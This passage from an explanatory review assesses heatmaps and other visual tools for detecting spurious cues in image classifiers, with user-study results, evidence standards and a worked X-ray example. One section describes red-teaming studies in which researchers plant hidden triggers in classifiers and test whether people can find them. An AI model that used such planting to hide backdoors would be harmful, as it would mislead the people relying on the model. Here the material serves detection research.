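| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier relied on it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the classifier that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal map than those of the classifier that relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the classifier, but weak evidence of a fault by itself.

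To simulate a cue that nobody suspects, the researchers compared the two classifiers' maps of images without a tag. They conclude that the maps give no warning of the cue. The similarity scores support this for Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.75 on images of hands, but less clearly for the other methods. Those scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps did differ. The difference would still be of little use to a developer, because the developer has no sound classifier to compare with and the image has no tag for the map to mark.

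*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But a difference that a program can measure helps a person only if they can notice it and work out its cause. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) also compared displays from normal and abnormally trained models. The displays revealed drastic abnormalities but often failed to reveal subtle ones or to single out the images that contained a spurious cue.

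The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some were told about possible spurious cues. As before, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier. The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown with the answers | Not told, sound | Not told, reliant | Told, sound | Told, reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
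| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned about the cues, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating of the reliant classifier from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. Influential training images lowered the rating of the sound classifier too, so they did not help people tell the two apart. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the reliant classifier. The warning did not change the median ratings of people who saw heatmaps.

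### Cues without a place

All four heatmap methods struggled to reveal reliance on background blur, even when it was known. Unlike the tag and stripes, which have a visible shape in a particular place, blur is a property of the background. A map can mark the whole background without distinguishing its blur from its other properties.

TCAV can test properties that have no location in the image, because the user supplies examples of them, but it also failed to detect the classifier's reliance on blur. The ranking of influential training images did better, since blurred images moved up the ranking when the classifier relied on blur. Someone who did not suspect blur would still have to notice what those images had in common.

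Similar results come from *planted triggers*, which are features that researchers have trained a classifier to associate with a particular wrong label. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 12 triggers, which were small pasted pictures, everyday objects such as forks, and visual styles that covered the whole image. Participants saw synthetic images made with one of nine tools, with 100 people per tool, and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

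With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. Showing them the images from all nine tools together worked better, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools was generally successful for styles. Pictures of the label's class score helped more than pictures of the internal units most strongly connected to it, which is a problem for anyone who searches for faults by browsing units.

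Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger. Most of the methods struggled to locate the trigger better than an edge detector did. Synthetic images can reveal a trigger that appears in none of the developer's photographs, which a heatmap cannot do because it only highlights parts of an existing image.

Choosing from eight options is easier than thinking of the answer, so these scores probably overstate how well people would discover a trigger. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that included four secret triggers. Entrants had to name each one without options, and 15 of the 20 guesses across the five entries were right. Two entries correctly named all four triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of them, by Yun and colleagues,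 also set a new record on the original 12 triggers.

This is good evidence that visual tools can help experts find unknown faults. But the entrants knew that the classifier had four hidden triggers and which wrong label each one produced, two things a developer usually doesn't know. Casper and colleagues also report that style triggers remained hard to find.

One entrant had to change the standard method of feature visualisation because images made to maximise a label's score tended to show the label's ordinary features rather than the trigger. So a drum-like picture for a "drum" unit is weak evidence that nothing else activates the unit.

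### Tools that name or group cues automatically

The other entry that found all four secret triggers used *TextCAVs* (2024), which replaces TCAV's example images with words. A second network that relates images to text converts each word into a direction in the classifier's activations, and the program ranks words by how strongly they affect a label's score. The user can test a new suspicion by typing it. To search automatically, the entrant looked for words that affected the altered classifier but not an ordinary one. Developers whose classifier picked up its faults by accident have no clean copy to compare it with. The ranking also covers only words that a person or program has listed.

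*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for faults without human inspection. It traces how concepts inside a vision transformer affect one another, and looks for concepts that the model relies on for a label but that rarely appear with that label in unbiased data. The paper gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". The result depends on the data used for comparison. If nearly every husky in that data also stands on snow, the method will not flag snow.

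*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) scores ImageNet photographs using boxes that people drew around the objects and maps of how much each image patch influences the classifier's answer. The scores can help find images in which the surroundings influence the answer too much. But the method relies on the misleading cue being outside the box, so it would not flag a classifier that recognised huskies by their collars.

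The 2026 study by Delzer and Bender is a demanding test of SpRAy. They used it to separate images with and without a known cue, in collections where the combinations that broke the pattern were very rare, often ten images out of 1,000. The results depended heavily on the cue:

| Cue | Result of grouping the heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Background brightness in simple synthetic images | Nearly perfect |
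| Boldness of a watermark | Poor in one version of the data, unusable in the other |
| Colour cast of tissue images | Partly successful |
| Size of an ovarian follicle | Moderately successful |
| Gender, for a classifier of hair colour | Unusable |

The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's original success was finding a tag. Of the 30 images SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, only six belonged there. One reason may be that every photograph had a watermark and only its boldness varied, which makes the cue less distinct than a tag that is either present or absent.

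SpRAy's success with brightness is an exception to the rule that heatmaps miss cues with no particular location in the image. SpRAy can group attributions from a layer inside the network, where brightness may have its own channels even though it affects the same pixels as other features. The best layer for brightness was in the middle of the network, and finding it took trial and error.

Fully automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so Delzer and Bender had to plot the heatmaps as points and draw the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have reproduced their results. For cues other than brightness, SpRAy was therefore more a way to check for a suspected fault than to discover a new one.

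Some of its failures may have revealed other faults in the classifier, however. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue, and faces by background colour instead of gender. The researchers treat these as distractions from the cues they were studying, but a developer looking for unknown faults would want to know about them. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not measure how much either affected accuracy.

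Another approach doesn't require anyone to name the cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, then has a "teacher" judge whether the correct label has changed too. If a face is still smiling but the classifier no longer labels it as smiling, the altered image exposes a fault, and the method adds it to the training data with its correct label. The teacher can judge this from the smile alone, without noticing the watermark.

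When Delzer and Bender tested this method, it raised accuracy on the balanced smile photographs from 51.3% to 79.6%, and it gave the best average accuracy in six of their nine comparisons. As the teacher, they used a second classifier trained on balanced data instead of a human expert. On one version of the tissue images, the method brought no improvement.

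## What evidence a claim from a visual explanation needs

A heatmap that marks a hospital tag gives a developer something to test, but many researchers rely on the heatmap alone. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, measured how often this happens in research on agents that play Atari games. These agents are networks that take the game's screen as input and choose the next move. Of the 90 papers they searched, 11 used heatmaps as evidence about an agent, and those 11 contained 46 claims. All 46 equated the highlighted area with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence.

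Some of these claims were untestable as written. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against "misunderstood". Annasamy and Sycara, by contrast, tested their claim. Their heatmaps suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route, so they placed one extra pellet beside the route. The agent carried on as before and didn't eat the pellet. If it had turned aside to eat it, that would have been evidence against memorisation.

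The survey is old and covers only games. Joshi and colleagues more recently examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. Roughly half used wording that could imply more than the method supports, such as "encodes" where the evidence was only a correlation. The share ranges from 47% to 54%, depending on how one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the labelling. The count concerns wording, and a finding can be correct even if its description is too strong.

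### From a heatmap to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim from a visual explanation in one form: these things are highlighted, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. Their main example is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a brick wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and heatmaps highlight the tunnel. In the recommended form, the claim would be that the bricks are highlighted, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

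The next step is to change the content of the image and see whether the prediction holds. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A *distortion* alters pixels but nothing in the game. Most heatmap methods work this way, for example by blurring a patch.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game but keeps the concept in question, as when the wall is a mirror image of itself.
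- A *fat-hand* change alters more than the experimenter meant to alter.

The same distinctions apply to photographs. Mirroring a photograph of a husky doesn't change its correct label. But replacing the snow with a lawn may also remove the dog's shadow, so either change could explain a different answer from the classifier.

For their own tests, they used versions of the games that let the experimenter set every object's position, so the altered screens were ones the game could produce. In Breakout they moved the tunnel sideways. An agent that looks for tunnels should have produced much the same highlighting at the new position, but the highlighting faded when the tunnel moved left and grew when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, though it may still aim at them in some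 places.

When an agent played the video game Amidar, heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it at intervals. The agent did worse, to varying degrees, while the heatmaps stayed nearly the same. The heatmaps had highlighted something that affected the agent's play, but they did not show which changes to it would make the agent play worse.

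A third test examined the impression that enemies light up more as they come closer. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation, which is a little too strong. With heatmaps made by blurring, the correlation between distance and highlighting was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, a weak effect in the expected direction. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13. Someone who only watched the game could therefore have found modest evidence for a claim that the experiment did not support.

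Two of the three tests measure changes in the heatmap rather than in the agent's behaviour. If such a test fails, either the hypothesis or the heatmap method may be wrong. Image classifiers allow a more direct test, since anyone with access to the classifier can edit a photograph and see how the classifier labels the new version.

### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame much of the trouble on intuition. They repeat Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of random noise. The image that activates it most may be plain grey, which looks nothing like the noise.

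A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each varies independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1, the resulting noise image's distance from plain grey is about √150,528, or 388, and rarely differs from that by more than 2. Plain grey is the most probable single image, but almost no noise image is close to it. This is surprising to anyone who pictures a bell curve, where most cases lie near the middle.

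They also warn that people who inspect pictures by eye can unintentionally select striking examples and read their own expectations into the rest, as in a Rorschach test. They advise researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels. In practice this means showing where the chosen examples lie in the whole distribution, adding a baseline such as an edge detector, and quantifying the effect. If a method is supposed to inform people, researchers should test whether it does.

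The paper strengthens one hypothesis in four steps. Adapted to the channel that supposedly detects dog faces, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Dog-face channels are the foundation of how the classifier works. Nothing could refute this, because "foundation" has no agreed meaning.
2. If dog faces matter to the classifier, it has a channel that responds to them. This could fail, but finding such a channel says little about whether the classifier uses it.
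3. If the classifier needs the channel, switching it off will lower accuracy on dogs.
4. If single channels do the work, switching them off will lower accuracy on photographs with dog faces in proportion to how selectively each responds to faces. If the work is spread over many channels, removing a direction across them will do more damage.

Most activation displays support only the second statement. The difference matters because Leavitt and Morcos had earlier trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to particular labels, and the networks could largely do without such units. Some performed better. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, but the result shows that a coherent set of pictures is a poor guide to a unit's importance.

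### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many interpretability methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. One of the paper's examples is the heatmaps that survived scrambling in the randomisation tests. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like a survey average. Such an estimate needs a range of uncertainty and a comparison with a *null model*, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism.

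To run the comparison, a researcher first chooses a number *T* for how well the explanation does its job. For a heatmap, this could be the correlation between the attributions and the real effects of altering each region. The researcher computes *T* for the trained network and for *B* null networks, and then

p = (1 + number of null networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that null networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with only one it is 1/2. Comparing a trained network with a single random one can therefore never give a significant result in this test, however different their heatmaps look.

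The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. The paper trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of a language network. The classifiers beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy distinguishable from that obtained from the same layer in 100 randomly reset copies of the network. Random layers preserve much of the information already in the words. The same doubt applies to a heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph more often than chance, because the photograph alone may produce that result, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

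Uncertainty also comes from the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed one model's behaviour on one task in thousands of defensible ways. Two analyses picked at random led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim, at 41%, traced the behaviour to early layers, and the next, at 28%, to late ones. A researcher who runs only one analysis won't see that other defensible analyses lead to different claims.

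### Explanations that fit equally well

Two explanations can fit everything measured so far, so more data doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network whose input is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off B sees that the output is still correct and concludes that A produces it. Someone who switches off A concludes the same about B. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't settle the question, since both name one unit.

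A different experiment can distinguish these explanations. If the input is set to 0 and A is forced to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation that names only B fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that names only A. Only the explanation that names both units predicts every case correctly. The paper says that until someone has run those experiments, the correct report is that either unit is enough.

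If a husky's face and its coat are each enough for the classifier to label it a husky, covering only one of them won't change the label. To test whether each is enough, we can show the classifier the face on an animal without the coat, and the coat on an animal without the face. We know which experiments to try in this case, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish between the candidate explanations, and the paper leaves that as an open problem.

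### Objections to these standards

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend looking at pictures without statistics. The first people to see cells through a microscope needed no error bars, because the pattern was too intricate to be noise or a fault in the lens. They call this the "signal of structure". They add that a young field doesn't yet know which hypotheses to test, and that measuring a number carefully is pointless if it doesn't track the property of interest. In their own work, summary statistics once made a training method look promising until they inspected the features it produced.

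This is a good defence of exploration, and the proposals above are mostly consistent with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Leavitt and Morcos want intuition as a starting point. The disagreement is about what a researcher may assert afterwards. Olah and Jermyn also make an exception for certain heatmaps, whose structure comes mostly from the photograph. Their argument works better for images synthesised from noise, which have no photograph to supply structure. Even there, it shows only that the network contains some structure, not that a unit detects dog faces.

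*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) gives a way to compute a p-value for a highlighted region. One of its null hypotheses is that the region's average signal is the same in the image and in a reference image. A low p-value then means that the region looks different from the reference, which could be true even of a tag that the classifier ignores.

Another objection is that a comparison with random weights is an easy test to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this, and Binder and colleagues found that maps of pure noise pass easily. A random network lacks everything the classifier learned, whereas a better null model would lack only the claimed mechanism. For a claim about a hospital tag, it could be a classifier trained on similar X-rays in which the tag is equally common under every label. Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison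 in 2022 and found that heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it, which random weights could not have revealed. The drawback is having to train another network. Null models that need less computation, such as a network with one block reset, answer narrower questions, so researchers have to name the one they used.

Statistics also don't prevent researchers from choosing a question that their preferred explanation is bound to win. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and asks only that researchers disclose their choice. Deciding in advance what would count as failure is a stronger safeguard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, requires developers to state what results could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either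 publicly or with a credible third party. The same approach could be applied to claims from visual explanations.

### The scanner tag: an invented example

Suppose a classifier labels a hospital's chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear", and one of the hospital's scanners prints a tag in the corner of each image it takes. A developer sees the tag highlighted in the heatmaps of ten tagged X-rays and concludes that the classifier relies on it.

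Ten out of ten sounds conclusive. Let q be the true share of tagged X-rays whose heatmap does not mark the tag. If the developer drew the images at random, the chance of seeing no exception among n images is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest q that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the heatmaps mark the tag in all 10 of 10 randomly chosen X-rays, the tag could still go unmarked in up to 26% of X-rays, at 95% confidence. For 100 out of 100, the limit is 3%. These limits don't apply if the developer picked the X-rays because their heatmaps looked striking.

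Even 100 out of 100 would only describe the heatmaps, and all of them could share one error, like the ten plausible maps in the Bayes example. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues means that the developer also can't safely infer the effect of an edit from the attributions. To find out, the developer would have to edit the X-rays and run the classifier on them.

The developer draws two random sets of 200 X-rays that were not used to train the classifier or to form the suspicion. The first set contains untagged X-rays that the classifier labels clear, and the second contains tagged X-rays that it labels pneumonia. The developer then makes two edited copies of each X-ray. In the first set, one copy has the tag added in its usual corner, and the other has a control patch there, of the same size and brightness but with meaningless marks. In the second set, one copy has the tag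 painted out to match its surroundings, and the other has an area of the same size painted out in a different corner.

Before running the classifier, the developer writes down which results would support or refute the claim. The test compares the percentage of answers that the tag edit and the control edit each change in the expected direction. The claim stands if, in both sets, the tag edit's percentage is higher by at least five points at the lower end of the 95% range for the difference. It is refuted if the upper end is below five points in both sets. Any other result leaves the claim undecided.

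| Edit | Answers changed by the tag edit | Answers changed by the control edit | Difference in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag added, "clear" to "pneumonia" | 58 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 26 (20 to 32) |
| Tag removed, "pneumonia" to "clear" | 30 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 13 (8 to 18) |

(The ranges take account of the pairing. They assume that five of the six X-rays and three of the four that changed with the control edit also changed with the tag edit.)

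The claim stands, and the developer can now state it more exactly. Adding the tag changes the label from "clear" to "pneumonia" in 26 more X-rays per hundred than adding a meaningless patch does. But 170 of the 200 tagged X-rays kept their label without the tag, so in most of them something else was enough to produce it. The developer should also record the probabilities, because the label stays the same even when the probability falls from 99% to 60%. If the control patch had changed 55 answers instead of six, the classifier would seem to react to almost anything in that corner. Only the removal test would then support the claim, and by the developer's rule the claim would be undecided.

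Comparing accuracy on tagged and untagged X-rays would have been quicker, but the two groups may differ in other ways. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* describes a real case in which coloured patches appeared only in images of benign skin lesions. The researchers removed patches from benign images and inserted them into malignant ones. Without the patches, the classifier still recognised many benign lesions, though less confidently. Even after the patches were removed, it did better on images that had originally contained one than on those that never had. The patches may have been more common in easy cases. If so, a plain comparison of accuracy would have overstated the classifier's reliance on them.

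The result of the hypothetical test applies only to this tag and to X-rays like those in the test. A hospital whose scanners print a different tag would have to repeat the test.

### What each claim needs

Editing images won't settle claims about people or about a classifier's individual answers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) notes that only a user study can refute a claim about what people can predict. A claim about an individual answer needs evidence that the heatmap helps people catch mistakes that the classifier's own confidence wouldn't reveal.

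Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps help detect errors in 303,768 decisions by each of two classifiers, at the hospital where they were trained and at two others. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was in the relevant part of the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on confidence. The addition never raised the detector's area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) by more than 0.011. For one classifier, the relation between heatmap concentration and correct answers reversed from one hospital to another, so adding the measure made the detector worse.

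A heatmap that does not highlight a cue is also weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. The review *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* warns that maps may highlight large anatomical structures even when the classifier uses scanner artefacts elsewhere in the image.

The table lists the minimum evidence each type of claim needs. "New images" are images used neither to train the classifier nor to form the claim.

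| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | What a display alone contributes |
|---|---|---|
| This region affected this score | Alter the region in this image in more than one way, and compare with an equal-sized region elsewhere | An occlusion map is already such a measurement, for one kind of cover; other heatmaps suggest where to try |
| The classifier relies on this cue | Add and remove the cue on randomly drawn new images, with control edits and a refuting result fixed beforehand | A candidate cue |
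| The classifier does not use this cue | The same test, with enough images to show that any effect is below a stated limit | Very little, since a heatmap can miss a cue in use |
| This channel detects dog faces | Responses to random images from the channel's whole range, counting both missed faces and false alarms | A guess at what to call the channel |
| The classifier uses this channel for "husky" | Alter the channel's activation on new images, and compare the change in score with that from altering other channels | No evidence of an effect on the score, unless the display includes attributions |
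| People who see the display can predict the classifier | Predictions on new images, against a group that saw the same images and answers without the display | A feeling of understanding, which may be wrong |
| This particular answer is right | Evidence from the place of use that the display catches errors which confidence misses | Sometimes a reason to look again |
| The classifier is sound | No test can show this outright; tests for each listed fault, and accuracy on data from new sources, support a narrower claim | Possibly a fault, but never proof that there are none |
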